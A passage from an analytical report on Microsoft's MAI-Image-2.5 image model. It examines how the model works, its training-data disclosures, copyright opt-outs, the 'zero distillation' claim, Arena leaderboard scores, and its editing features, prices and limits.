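The network also receives the prompt at every step. During training, each image comes with a caption, and the network learns to predict the direction for that image given that caption. During generation, the user's prompt replaces the caption. The average is then mainly over pictures that fit the prompt, and a more detailed prompt leaves fewer of them. For example, "a bicycle" could be any color and face either way, while "a red bicycle leaning against a white wall, seen from the left" rules out most of those alternatives before the first step.

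In Qwen's model, a language model that can also interpret pictures converts each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. The image network processes these lists together with the developing picture, so any word can affect any part of the picture. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, an eighth as wide and an eighth as high, and a decoder restores the full size at the end. For a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture, compression reduces about 3.1 million color values to about 262,000 numbers. If Microsoft does the same, the "pixel" in the example above is one of these compressed values, but the arithmetic doesn't change.

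Editing also requires the original picture as input. Qwen passes it through the language model to capture what it shows, and through the compressor to preserve details such as the texture of a face. Both results go to the image network. Microsoft claims that its model can change an object while keeping the layout intact, which requires both kinds of information, but the company hasn't described how the model gets that information.

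### Lettering and lighting

Image models have long been bad at spelling. According to *TextPecker* (2026), a paper on the problem, the prevailing explanation is that information about the text degrades or gets lost when the model encodes the prompt. A typical encoder receives "billboard" as one or two tokens instead of nine letters, so the image network has to learn from examples which shapes belong to those tokens. Some developers have switched to encoders that read text byte by byte, and others add special tokens for words that should appear in the picture. Recent general models do well without either change, but they still blur, distort or omit characters.

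Compression makes small text even harder, because the decoder has to restore thin strokes from a few numbers, so Qwen retrained its decoder on documents, slides and posters. The training error also does little to correct the problem, because one missing stroke affects very few pixels and barely changes the average, even though a reader will spot it at once.

Training has a similar problem with consistent lighting. The standard flow-matching error has no term for where a lamp is or which way its shadows should fall. The network has to learn this from photographs, and a shadow on the wrong side of a cup increases the error only slightly.

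*Shedding Light* (Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 16 image models had learned to match the direction of light in a scene. The researchers used photographs of 1,006 indoor scenes, each containing a real gray ball. They covered the ball, asked each model to paint a new one in its place, and compared the direction of the light on the two. The best model had a median error of about 11 degrees and the worst about 35. Newer and larger models were no more accurate than older and smaller ones.

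Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?* They took about 1,000 pairs of photographs of rooms, with a lamp off and then on, and asked six editing models to switch the lamp on or off in the picture. The best results were "remarkably consistent" with the real photographs, and Google's Nano Banana Pro came first. All the models made more errors in areas that received little light from the lamp. The task may have been easier because the lamp was visible, whereas the models in the other test had to work out the light's direction from its effects on the room.

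Neither group tested a Microsoft model. Microsoft claims that MAI-Image-2.5 takes lighting into account when it edits, but it published no measurement of this. Arena's votes can't replace that measurement. Giroux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people began to notice inconsistent lighting only at errors of roughly 30 to 40 degrees, so a developer that relies on human votes has little reason to correct a 15-degree error. The researchers suspect that developers train their models to make attractive pictures more than physically accurate ones.

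### More than a billion images

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.5* (2026), last updated on 31 May, follows the EU's template with some extra questions. Microsoft ticked the highest range for the number of images, "more than 1 billion", and put the amount of text between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

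The images and captions came from several kinds of source:

| Source | What Microsoft disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Text and images from Wikipedia | The names of the other datasets |
| Web crawl | Images and their descriptions, collected by Bingbot from February 2024 to May 2026 | The names of the websites |
| Commercial licenses | Images licensed from rightsholders or their representatives | The licensors |
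| Other private datasets | Images and machine-written captions | The suppliers, because the contracts are confidential |
| Synthetic data | Captions from AI models, and signs rendered with 3D software | The quantities and most of the AI models |

Microsoft gives no proportions, so licensed images could make up most of the collection or a tiny part of it. Qwen did publish a breakdown of its images by subject: about 55% nature and general objects, 27% design, 13% people and 5% synthetic.

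Microsoft gathered training pictures and their alt text from the crawl by Bingbot, the program that collects pages for its search engine. Alt text is the short description that a web page can attach to an image. The crawl was heavily skewed toward "a handful of large social platforms and hosts". Microsoft removed duplicates and filtered for watermarks, image quality and unsafe content. It also looked for pictures of people, from portraits to full-body shots, and for pictures with complicated lighting and shadows.

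Microsoft answered "No" to both questions about user data, which ask about people's use of the model and of Microsoft's other services. The collection could still contain material made by ordinary users, because a holiday photo posted publicly on another company's social platform would count as crawled data.

Alt text often has too little detail to teach a model much. The alt text for a shop's photograph of a wooden chair beside a window might be only a product code. Microsoft therefore had vision-language models write new captions for many of the images. The longer captions help the network connect specific words with specific parts of a picture, but they can lose information. Qwen kept some original captions because they contained names, such as those of plants and cartoon characters, that its captioning model didn't always recognize.

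To improve the model's spelling, Microsoft's staff used an open-source 3D program to make pictures of billboards and other objects with words on them. They chose the words themselves, so the captions could match the lettering exactly. In later human votes, MAI-Image-2.5 improved on MAI-Image-2 most in text rendering, but these pictures can't be the whole reason, because Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) already lists them.

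The two summaries are nearly identical. Microsoft changed the model's name and the dates, and extended the crawl by four months. But the new model's main new ability is editing pictures. Models usually learn this from examples that contain an original image, an instruction and the finished result. The summary doesn't mention such examples, and the model card describes the training set only as images paired with text descriptions.

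### Opt-outs and copyright

Website owners can keep their pictures out of Microsoft's training data by publishing instructions for crawlers in a file called robots.txt or by adding tags to individual pages. Microsoft followed these instructions. It also excluded content behind passwords and paywalls, and websites that the US Trade Representative lists as notorious markets for piracy and counterfeits.

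These rules matter legally in the EU, where companies may generally make copies for text and data mining of works they can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Microsoft has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which commits signatories to respect such reservations.

The robots.txt opt-out works better for the owner of a website than for someone who posts pictures on it. An illustrator with a page on a large social platform can't edit the platform's robots.txt file, and the crawl drew heavily on such platforms. Microsoft also applied the robots.txt rules as they stood when it accessed the data for training, so a site that opted out in June was too late to keep its images out of the version released that month.

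Microsoft said the training data included material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and referred readers to its entry on private datasets. That entry covers material from suppliers, which Microsoft checked for usage rights. It doesn't cover the web crawl, though most photographs on the web are also under copyright.

Microsoft's two documents also differ on the EU release date. The model card gives 2 June, while the data summary, updated two days earlier, lists it as "Coming soon".

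In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the earlier summary, for MAI-Image-2, 70% for transparency (a C+) and 46% for usefulness (a D+). Of the sections graded on both measures, the one on private data did best, with 89% for transparency and full marks for usefulness. The section on public datasets got 30% and 44%. The lab found that Microsoft mostly followed the template but answered some important questions in general terms where the template encourages detail. These grades apply only to the MAI-Image-2 summary, but the later one contains most of the same answers.

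### Clean data and "zero distillation"

On 2 June, Suleyman (2026) announced seven Microsoft AI models, including MAI-Image-2.5, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. He presented Microsoft AI's data as a reason to buy them, writing that the company had built all seven "with zero distillation" and didn't rely on "unlicensed or opaque data".

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's abilities. It is usually cheaper than training only on original data. In its technical report, Microsoft AI objected that the resulting abilities are harder to steer and less robust. There is also a commercial reason to avoid distillation, because a company that wants to depend less on OpenAI gains less from a model trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

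Microsoft had changed the post by 8 June. The updated version no longer attributes "zero distillation" to all seven models, but says "We don't distill from other labs" and describes the datasets as "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade". Suleyman's original statement that Microsoft AI trains from scratch now covers only its reasoning models. The promise of no unlicensed data remains in a later paragraph. Microsoft doesn't explain the changes in the post. In the keynote speech of 2 June, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), "zero distillation" referred only to the text model MAI-Thinking-1, so the first version of the post may simply have applied the claim too broadly.

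According to the data summary, one of the models that captioned the training images was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which captioned about 1,000 of them. This is awkward for either version. The entry refers to "training 2", apparently a leftover from the summary for MAI-Image-2, so Microsoft may have copied it by mistake. But Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) repeats the entry with the new model's name filled in, which makes a copying error less likely.

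Microsoft can reasonably deny that MAI-Image-2.5 was distilled. A thousand captions in a collection of more than a billion images is less than one in a million. GPT-4o contributed only text, and nothing in the summary suggests that MAI-Image-2.5 learned to draw by copying another image generator. The only synthetic images Microsoft describes are the ones its staff made with 3D software. Microsoft also had a license to use OpenAI's models and ran the captioning models on its own computers. Machine-written captions are common in this field, and few engineers would call a model distilled because of them.

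However, "zero" may be an overstatement, because captions do pass on knowledge. The image model learns from them which words go with which shapes, so if the captioning model labels a viola as a violin, the image model may learn the same mistake. Microsoft doesn't explain what the 1,000 captions were for. If it used them to train or check another captioning model, they could have had a large influence despite their small number.

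Microsoft named GPT-4o only as an example of the models that produced its synthetic data. It says the models were licensed or open source but doesn't name the others. Some of the data it bought also came with machine-written captions, and there could be far more than 1,000 of these. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data from language models in the first and largest stage of training its text model, a stricter standard that MAI-Image-2.5 would not meet.

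The evidence supports the narrow claim that Microsoft didn't train MAI-Image-2.5 to imitate a rival image generator, but not the broader claim of "zero distillation". Microsoft was right to remove that phrase.

The claim about licensing is weaker. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, at first wondered whether Microsoft's new text models might be the first useful ones to avoid unlicensed web data, but the technical report showed him that MAI-Thinking-1's training data came largely from a crawl of the public web. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* concluded that Microsoft was doing what every other AI company does while marketing its data as especially clean. The article compared relying on opt-outs to assuming that people who leave their doors unlocked have agreed to a burglary.

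Willison and The Decoder based their criticism on the report about the text model, but the image model's data summary also describes a large web crawl. Following robots.txt does not give a company a license to the pictures it collects. Microsoft may still have been legally entitled to use unlicensed pictures under the EU's data mining rules or the American doctrine of fair use, though courts were still working out how fair use applies to AI training.

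"Clean" is easier to defend if it means filtered, since Microsoft removed duplicates, unsafe images and known piracy sites, and honored opt-outs. "Traceable" may also be true inside the company, which presumably knows where each picture came from. Outsiders can't trace the images, because the summary names only Wikipedia as a source. A photographer can't find out from anything Microsoft has published whether MAI-Image-2.5 learned from a particular picture.

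## 26 May 2026: third place on Arena and what it measured

Microsoft AI announced MAI-Image-2.5 a week before Build, Microsoft's annual developer conference. It called the model a "step change in quality" over MAI-Image-2 and said the main improvements were in lettering, stylized illustration and commercial pictures. It also claimed that the model followed instructions closely and could reason about objects, lighting, scale and spatial relationships. That day, people could check these claims only on Arena, where the model was listed as "mai-image-2.5-preview". Microsoft AI didn't mention in its announcement that the ranked model was a preview.

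The announcement came with six sample pictures, including an ice cream tub labeled "D'Arcy's" and a bag of "Chipchips". Microsoft AI posted four more on X, all for a candle brand called ORVA, with the name on jars, on bottles and embossed in paper. Microsoft AI chose these pictures, and a one-word brand name is an easy spelling test. The blind votes on Arena are better evidence because users wrote the prompts.

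### Close to Google, far behind OpenAI

Arena's post put MAI-Image-2.5 in third place with a score of 1,254. The table that Arena (2026) published on 3 June gives the model the same score, and it closely reflects the launch-day rankings if the two models added on 3 June, from Reve and Ideogram, are excluded. The last column below converts the score gaps into the share of votes, excluding ties, that MAI-Image-2.5 should win against each model.

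| Place without the two newcomers | Model | Score | Votes | Expected share for MAI-Image-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2 | 1384 ± 6 | 44,141 | 32% |
| 2 | Nano Banana 2 | 1269 ± 4 | 74,709 | 48% |
| 3 | MAI-Image-2.5 | 1254 ± 7 | 10,132 | |
| 4 | Probably Nano Banana Pro | 1245 ± 4 | 113,159 | 51% |
| 5 | Almost certainly GPT-Image-1.5 | 1242 ± 4 | 117,560 | 52% |
| 9 | MAI-Image-2 | 1183 ± 5 | 48,721 | 60% |

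The models ranked second to fifth were so close that a user would have had trouble telling which was best from a handful of pictures. The Decoder judged MAI-Image-2.5 level with Nano Banana 2 and clearly behind OpenAI's model. That is a fair summary, although Google's small lead was probably real, since the two intervals don't overlap.

MagicShot, a company that sells access to several image generators, wrote in *Microsoft Just Launched 7 In-House AI Models at Build 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was "roughly 72+ points" ahead of Microsoft's model. The actual gap was 130 points. MagicShot probably confused the gap with the improvement over MAI-Image-2, which the same article also lists as 72.

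MAI-Image-2.5's third place was less certain on launch day than a week later, because the model had fewer votes. Arena's (2026) table for cartoon, anime and fantasy prompts, dated 25 May, included 2,109 votes for it. About two in five of MAI-Image-2's votes were on such prompts, so if the same was true of MAI-Image-2.5, it had about 5,000 votes in total. Models with that many votes usually have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. MAI-Image-2.5's interval would then have started at about 1245 and overlapped with those of the two models below it. Under Arena's rules, its plausible places at launch would have been third to fifth.

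On 2 June, Microsoft described MAI-Image-2.5's narrow lead over GPT-Image-1.5 and a high-resolution version of Nano Banana Pro in two ways. The model card rated the new model "on par with" them, while Microsoft AI's blog post said that the new model's scores "surpass" theirs. Both statements are defensible, but the model card gives a better idea of what a customer would notice.

The blog post still listed MAI-Image-2.5 as third for text-to-image, which was correct when Microsoft AI published it. Reve's new model arrived the next day and took second place. After eight days in third place, MAI-Image-2.5 had dropped to fourth by 5 June, with 1253 ± 6 points from 12,100 votes (Arena, 2026).

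In the 3 June table, MAI-Image-1 has 1093 points, MAI-Image-2 has 1183 and MAI-Image-2.5 has 1254. The first upgrade added 90 points and the second added 71, so voters noticed a bigger difference the first time, and "step change" is a generous description of the latest improvement. The second upgrade still moved Microsoft's best model from eighth place to third, because five competing models scored between 1183 and 1254.

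### Where the model improved

Microsoft's model card breaks the scores down by type of prompt. The last column shows MAI-Image-2.5's gains over MAI-Image-2.

| Category | MAI-Image-2.5 | MAI-Image-2 | MAI-Image-1 | Gain over MAI-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1278 | 1186 ± 12 | 1069 ± 5 | +92 |
| Cartoon, anime and fantasy | 1268 | 1186 ± 14 | 1100 ± 5 | +82 |
| Product, branding and commercial design | 1263 | 1191 ± 11 | 1085 ± 5 | +72 |
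| 3D imaging and modeling | 1254 | 1184 ± 22 | 1096 ± 8 | +70 |
| Art | 1256 | 1191 ± 18 | 1104 ± 7 | +65 |
| Portraits | 1261 | 1201 ± 17 | 1095 ± 6 | +60 |
| Photorealistic and cinematic imagery | 1247 | 1201 ± 12 | 1104 ± 5 | +46 |
| Overall | 1254 | 1190 ± 8 | 1093 ± 4 | +64 |

Microsoft attributes these scores only to "human raters", but they almost certainly come from Arena, because the new model's overall score matches the one in Arena's launch post and its cartoon score matches the one in Arena's table of 25 May.

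The new model improved most where the old one was weak. On 9 April, Arena (2026) ranked MAI-Image-2 eighth for text rendering, 112 points behind the leader, and fifth for both photorealistic pictures and portraits. Microsoft AI had designed MAI-Image-2 with photorealism in mind, while MAI-Image-2.5 was about equally good in every category.

The gains in votes are moderate. The new model leads by 92 points on prompts that ask for text, which means voters should prefer its picture 63% of the time. On photorealistic prompts it leads by 46 points, so voters should prefer it 57% of the time. Photorealistic prompts are the most common kind on Arena, which probably explains why the overall gain of 64 points is smaller than the average of about 70 across the seven categories.

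The model card gives margins of error for both older models but not for MAI-Image-2.5. Arena's cartoon table gives the new model a margin of 13 points. MAI-Image-2 had a margin of 14 in that category in March, so the new model's other margins were probably also close to those of MAI-Image-2. On that assumption, the gains are 46 points for photorealism and 92 for text, each give or take about 17. Both improvements are then very likely real, and so is the difference between them. The order in the middle of the table is unreliable. The gain for 3D work would have a margin of about 30 points, which is too wide to tell whether the model improved more at 3D or at portraits.

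The Decoder's caption for Microsoft's chart of these results lists portraits among the three largest gains, but portraits had the second-smallest gain over MAI-Image-2. The caption better fits the chart's comparison with MAI-Image-1, where portraits gained 166 points and cartoons gained 168.

### Why the published gains differ

Arena reported an overall gain of 72 points over MAI-Image-2, but the figures in Microsoft's model card give 64. Both use the same score for the new model, so the difference must come from the old model's score. Arena's figure implies a score of 1182 for MAI-Image-2 in late May, and its 3 June table lists 1183, but the model card lists 1190. That score, its margin and all seven category scores match those Microsoft AI published in March in the card for MAI-Image-2. Microsoft evidently copied the old scores into the new card without updating them.

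MAI-Image-2 had lost about 8 points on Arena since March, probably through the usual drift in scores. Arena's 72 is the better figure because both scores come from the same calculation.

The same explanation works for cartoons. The model card gives a gain of 82 points, while Microsoft's developer page, *MAI-Image-2.5*, gives 90. Arena's table of 25 May lists the new model at 1268 and the old one at 1178, a difference of 90.

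The reported gain over MAI-Image-2 in text rendering is 92 points in the model card, 104 on the developer page and 107 on MagicShot. If the new model scored 1278 in each case, MAI-Image-2 would have scored 1186, 1174 and 1171. It scored 1186 in March and 1180 by 9 April, so a further fall to the low 1170s by late May is plausible. MagicShot doesn't give a source for its 107, but its other two gains, 90 for cartoons and 72 overall, match Arena's. The true gain was probably a little over 100 points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of votes against MAI-Image-2, compared with 63% for a gain of 92.

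Using older scores for MAI-Image-2 also hid how uneven the improvement was. By April, the old model's scores had risen to 1211 for photorealistic pictures and 1216 for portraits, and the new model beat those by only 36 and 45 points. These comparisons are rough because the tables come from different months, but they fit the same pattern as the text and cartoon figures, with the strong categories improving less than Microsoft's card suggests and the weak ones improving more.

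The developer page also gives an average gain of 74.5 points. Seven whole numbers can't have that average but eight can, so Microsoft probably counted the overall score as an eighth category, as The Decoder did when it described the chart. An average that includes the overall score alongside its components isn't very meaningful, and 72 is the better summary.

### What the votes can and can't confirm

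Microsoft AI's claim about lettering has the strongest support. MAI-Image-2.5 gained at least 28 more points for text than it did overall. If it only made more attractive pictures, it should have gained about the same number of points in every category, so voters were probably responding to the words themselves. But the score doesn't directly measure spelling accuracy, because voters may overlook a wrong letter in small print or prefer an attractive poster with one error to a dull one with none.

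A gain of 72 points also gives good support to the claim about commercial pictures. Part of that gain probably reflects the same improvement in lettering, since the two categories share prompts.

In the 25 May table, MAI-Image-2.5 was third for cartoon, anime and fantasy prompts, 7 points behind Google's best model and 134 behind OpenAI's. Its interval overlapped with that of Google's model, so it could have been second. OpenAI's second-best model, at 1248 ± 6, was clearly behind, so third place was more secure in this category than overall, even with fewer votes. The model's score in the "art" category, which also includes some illustration, improved by a less remarkable 65 points.

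Prompt following is harder to judge from votes, because raters used a single vote to judge both how well a picture matched the request and how good it looked. If a user asks for five people at a table, one model might draw four people in beautiful evening light, and the other might draw five in a flat, gray room. Some users will vote for the first picture, and their votes will count against the model that followed the instruction.

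A separate test would split the prompt into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the picture contains a table, whether people are sitting at it, and whether there are exactly five of them. A person or another AI model could then answer the questions without judging how good the picture looks. Microsoft's model card has no results from such a test. The votes suggest that MAI-Image-2.5 doesn't ignore prompts, since users would vote against images that did, but they don't show that it follows prompts more closely than its competitors do.

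The evidence on lighting is weaker still. No Arena category measures it separately, and the model improved least in the closest one, photorealistic and cinematic imagery. People also tend to overlook lighting errors, and neither Giroux and colleagues nor Küchler and colleagues tested a Microsoft model, so the only support for the claim is Microsoft's own statement.

The same goes for spatial relationships. A suitable test would use prompts such as "a blue cup behind and to the left of a red one" and check the positions. Arena's users write prompts like that, but Arena doesn't rank models separately on them. The Decoder's article also lists depth among Microsoft's claims. Microsoft AI's announcement didn't use that word, though its terms "scale" and "spatial relationships" are close in meaning.

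Artificial Analysis provides an independent check on overall quality, but not on each of these abilities. In its table from about September, MAI-Image-2.5 was tenth, 21 points behind Nano Banana 2, which had 1124. That gap implies that Microsoft's model would win 47% of votes between the two, almost the same as the 48% implied by Arena's scores, even though the two companies use different voters and prompts. Their results differ more for GPT-Image-2, against which MAI-Image-2.5 would win 40% of votes on Artificial Analysis and 32% on Arena.

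### The criticism of Arena

The best-known criticism of Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Singh, Nan and colleagues about the leaderboard for text models. The researchers objected that a few large companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4.

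Testing several versions of a model and picking the one with the highest score can inflate that score even if every vote is honest. Each version's score includes some random error, and the highest-scoring version will tend to be one that was lucky. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 8 points, the best score will on average be about 6 points too high.

The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the text leaderboard, while 83 models with openly available parameters had together received less than a third. A company can use such data to learn what Arena's users ask for and like. In the researchers' experiment, training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a test made from Arena prompts.

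Arena disputed the paper's accuracy and defended private testing. It invited all developers to submit more models and argued that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another chooses to run more tests. That answers the complaint about access but not the statistical one, because a company that runs more tests still gets more chances at a lucky score, even if its competitors could have run as many.

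Arena later addressed part of the problem. In September 2025, it began marking a score as preliminary if the model was tested anonymously before its release. The label stays until the model has collected enough new votes. Arena also added a filter against arbitrary voting that month, and it extended its removal of duplicate votes to text-to-image in January 2026.

Arena has since released the full history of its published leaderboards as a public dataset. In *Arena Leaderboard Dataset*, Arena said that outside scrutiny of its rankings partly inspired the release. Anyone can use the data to see whether a model's score fell after its launch. But the dataset covers only published rankings, so it doesn't show how many versions a company tested and abandoned.

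### Whether these problems affected MAI-Image-2.5

Arena's rules on private testing also apply to image models. Microsoft's model had more than 2,000 votes on cartoon prompts in the table for 25 May, so users must have been voting on it before the announcement. According to Arena's log, it joined the leaderboard a day later. Microsoft hasn't disclosed whether it tested other versions at the same time. It could have, since training was still under way and would have produced many intermediate versions.

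By 5 June the model had about 7,000 more votes than at launch, and its score had fallen by one point. If luck had made the launch score 6 points too high, those votes should have lowered it by three or four. This is only weak evidence against a lucky start, because random error could hide a small drop, but it makes a large boost unlikely. Even a 6-point boost wouldn't have changed the model's rank, because it was 9 points ahead of fourth place.

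MAI-Image-2.5 also had nothing like the fall of GPT-Image-2, which Arena put at 1,512 points in April and at 1384 by 3 June.

Companies also get unequal amounts of data from the image leaderboard. By total votes in the 3 June table, Google's models account for about 30% of all appearances, OpenAI's for about 10% and Microsoft's for less than 2%. If experience with Arena's users helps a company tune its models, Google had far more of it than Microsoft.

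Microsoft's new model appeared more often than the leaders after its launch, as Arena's rules allow. Between 3 and 5 June it gained 1,968 votes, about twice as many as either GPT-Image-2 or Nano Banana 2. The extra votes make its score more precise but don't raise it.

The votes from converted chat sessions could have caused a different bias. Those voters favored the company whose model they had just been using, and Arena announced no correction for this for images. Any effect probably worked against Microsoft, because its image models made up a small share of appearances.

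A more serious limitation is that Arena doesn't correct its image rankings for style. Its dataset includes style-adjusted rankings for text, vision, search and documents, but not for images. For text models, these adjust for features of presentation that can win votes without making an answer better. Strong contrast or a glossy finish might raise a picture's score in a similar way. Some of the 72 points could therefore come from a look that a company may want in its advertisements but that wouldn't help one that needs an accurate diagram.

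## 2 June 2026: release to developers, with editing, prices and safeguards

Microsoft AI released MAI-Image-2.5 at Build on 2 June 2026, one week after the model's Arena debut and a week before its own deadline. It also released a cheaper version, MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. Microsoft AI recommended the full model for the best pictures and Flash for high-volume work where speed and cost matter more. They are the first Microsoft image models that can edit pictures as well as generate them.

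Developers could call both models through Microsoft Foundry, and people could also try them on the MAI Playground. The full model was also available on OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through a single API. Alex Atallah, OpenRouter's chief executive, said its audience was 9 million developers. According to OpenRouter's model listing, *MicrosoftAI*, a single provider hosts the model and OpenRouter forwards every request to it. That provider is Microsoft's Azure, so OpenRouter's customers get the same model at the same price, with the same kind of safety filters.

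Microsoft AI advertised "production-ready image workflows", but Microsoft's sample code for the release called the model a private preview, for internal use only and not for production. The model card describes the Foundry release as a private preview that would expand to a public one. In September, Microsoft (2026) still listed both versions as previews, offered no service-level agreement (a contractual promise of reliability) and advised against using them in production.

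### What the model can edit

The model can replace or remove objects, change their color or other attributes, update text and remove motion blur. Microsoft also lists inpainting, which fills in part of a picture to match the rest.

To remove a parked car from a street scene, the model has to invent the pavement and shop front behind it, and it should also remove the car's shadow. To add a lamp, it has to choose a plausible size and angle. Microsoft AI says the model can do this because it understands scene structure, lighting and scale.

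Microsoft also claims that the model stays consistent over a series of edits. This matters because each edit produces a whole new picture, which the user may edit again, so a color shift too slight to notice after one edit could build up and become obvious after ten.

Microsoft AI's last major claim is that a person remains recognizable when an edit changes their pose, their expression or the camera angle. Turning a head from the front to the side is difficult because the model must generate parts of the face that the photograph doesn't show, and people who know the person will notice an error in the face sooner than one in the background. Microsoft AI published no test of likeness with the claim.

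OpenRouter later ran image models through a set of shared prompts. The results for the editing tasks, in OpenRouter's *Microsoft AI*, are mixed:

| Task | Place of MAI-Image-2.5 among 62 models |
|---|---|
| Remove one person from a street, with their shadow and reflection | Tied 1st |
| Put a decorated mug in a café without altering the mug | Tied 1st |
| Change only the words on a sign | Tied 5th |
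| Remove only the second of five cups on a shelf | Tied 33rd |

The first task is a good test of Microsoft's claim about lighting, because the model had to connect the person with a shadow on the pavement and a reflection in a window. No model did better on that task, but MAI-Image-2.5 ranked in the middle at removing a cup, which seems easier. Each result comes from a single prompt, and many models could tie for first place, so the table is more useful as a set of examples than as a ranking.

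Two of OpenRouter's prompts for new pictures tested spatial relationships. MAI-Image-2.5 tied for 39th of 60 when asked for a book partly hiding a mug, and for 42nd when asked for a cup and a bottle with accurate reflections in a bathroom mirror. These are poor results for a model that Microsoft AI credits with "complex visual reasoning", though two pictures aren't enough to refute the claim.

### How a developer's request works

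A developer first creates a deployment, a named copy of the model in the developer's own Azure account. A program can then send requests to one web address for new pictures and another for edits.

To request a new picture, a developer's program sends mainly a prompt and a size. To edit a picture, the program sends a JPEG or PNG file with an instruction. Microsoft gives the example "Turn this image into a clean futuristic product shot with studio lighting" in its June documentation. The reply contains the picture encoded as text, which the program decodes and saves as a PNG file.

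The documentation lists no way to mark an area of the picture for editing, so the user has to identify the object in words. This is harder for one face in a crowd than for "the red car". OpenRouter accepts only one picture per edit, so a user there can't ask the model to combine a portrait with a separate photograph of a jacket.

On Foundry, each side of a new picture must be at least 768 pixels long, and the picture can have at most 1,048,576 pixels in total. This rules out a banner of 1536 by 640 pixels, even though its total is within the limit. The longest side a developer can request is 1365 pixels, with the other at 768, which is almost exactly the 16:9 shape of a television screen.

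Microsoft also limited how many requests a customer could send per minute, depending on the customer's tier:

| Model | Lowest paid tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Image-2.5 | 2 | 12 |
| MAI-Image-2.5-Flash | 2 | 12 |
| MAI-Image-2 | 9 | 90 |
| MAI-Image-2-Efficient | 18 | 180 |

A catalog of 1,000 pictures takes about 83 minutes at 12 requests a minute and more than eight hours at two. MAI-Image-2-Efficient could get through the same catalog in under six minutes on the highest tier. Flash had the same limits as the full model, which were low for a model promoted for "fast, scalable production workloads", though customers could ask Microsoft for higher ones.

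Microsoft AI gave no timings for either version at launch. OpenRouter later listed the full model's median wait for an image as about 23 seconds in one snapshot and about 44 seconds in another. DeepLearning.AI had reported four to six seconds for Nano Banana 2. The measurements come from different services and dates, but the gap is large enough that MAI-Image-2.5 was probably slower.

### Second place for editing

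Arena added MAI-Image-2.5 to its image editing leaderboard on the day of the release. The model came second on the board for single-image edits, with 1403 ± 9 points. In the notes to the Build keynote, Microsoft AI compared this with 1389 ± 4 for Nano Banana 2 and 1388 ± 3 for Nano Banana Pro at 2K resolution.

Microsoft's model still trailed OpenAI's at editing, but by much less than at generating images from text. In the table that Arena (2026) published on 22 May, OpenAI's best editing model had 1467 ± 5 points. Google's scores moved by only a point or two between that table and the release, so comparing scores across the two dates is reasonably safe. On that comparison, Microsoft was 64 points behind, and voters should prefer its edit to OpenAI's about 41% of the time. On the text-to-image board, the gap was 130 points and the expected share was 32%.

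Second place was less secure than first. On 22 May, OpenAI's second-best model had 1392 ± 4 points and a model from xAI had 1388 ± 8. Both intervals extend to 1396, so they overlap with the interval for MAI-Image-2.5, which begins at 1394. Unless those scores changed over the next eleven days, Microsoft's model could plausibly have ranked anywhere from second to fourth. Its lead over Google was only slightly clearer, since the interval for Nano Banana 2 ended at 1393.

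The launch post's "surpass" and the model card's "on par" conflict for editing as well. MAI-Image-2.5 led Nano Banana Pro by 15 points, enough to win only about 52% of votes between the two, so "on par" is again more accurate. The card also gives only a top-three rank for editing, while the launch post gives second place. Microsoft's sample code dates the card to May, so Microsoft probably wrote that part before the final score was known.

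Some headlines overstated Microsoft's results. The Decoder's *Build 2026* said that Microsoft "tops Google in image generation". On Arena, Microsoft had passed Google's best model in editing, but Google's Nano Banana 2 was still 15 points ahead in text-to-image.

Artificial Analysis' separate *Image Editing Leaderboard* had MAI-Image-2.5 in seventh place, with 1113 ± 8 points, in a snapshot from about late September. Five of the six models above it came out after June. Among models available at the time of its release, it was second here too, 5 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 and 14 ahead of Nano Banana Pro, though the margins of error are wide enough to make these ties. Surprisingly, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 led it by only 9 points even at its "high" setting, so voters would choose Microsoft's edit over OpenAI's almost half the time.

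### The win-rate chart

Microsoft AI's launch post includes a chart of how often MAI-Image-2.5 won its editing matches on Arena. The chart uses blind votes from 31 May to 1 June and covers 12 categories of edit. Each bar shows the shares of matches that the model won, tied and lost. Microsoft AI ordered the categories by net advantage, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. It left out categories with fewer than 100 matches and all matches in which the voter rated both pictures poor.

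Dropping those matches raises the shares of wins, losses and ties. Suppose that in 1,000 matches the model wins 400, loses 300 and ties 100, and that both pictures are poor in the other 200. With every match included, it wins 40% and loses 30%, a lead of 10 points. Without the 200 failures, it wins 50% and loses 37.5%, a lead of 12.5 points. The model still has four wins for every three losses, so the exclusion can't change whether it wins more matches than it loses in a category.

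The chart's rule can change the order of the categories, however. A category with an 11-point advantage and no matches where both models failed would rank below the one in the example under this rule, but above it if Microsoft AI counted every match. The rule raises the advantage most in hard categories, where both models often fail.

Excluding the votes that rated both pictures poor also removes some evidence of how often the model produces a usable picture, which might be what a customer most wants to know. A photographer removing a stranger from a wedding picture needs a usable result, and a model that beats its rivals can still fail one time in five.

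At the minimum of 100 matches, a win share of 50% has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, and the net advantage has a margin of nearly 20. Two categories near the minimum could easily swap places if Arena repeated the votes. The model's overall margin of 9 points suggests it had roughly 5,000 editing votes at launch, so most categories probably had more than 100 matches, but small differences between bars still mean little.

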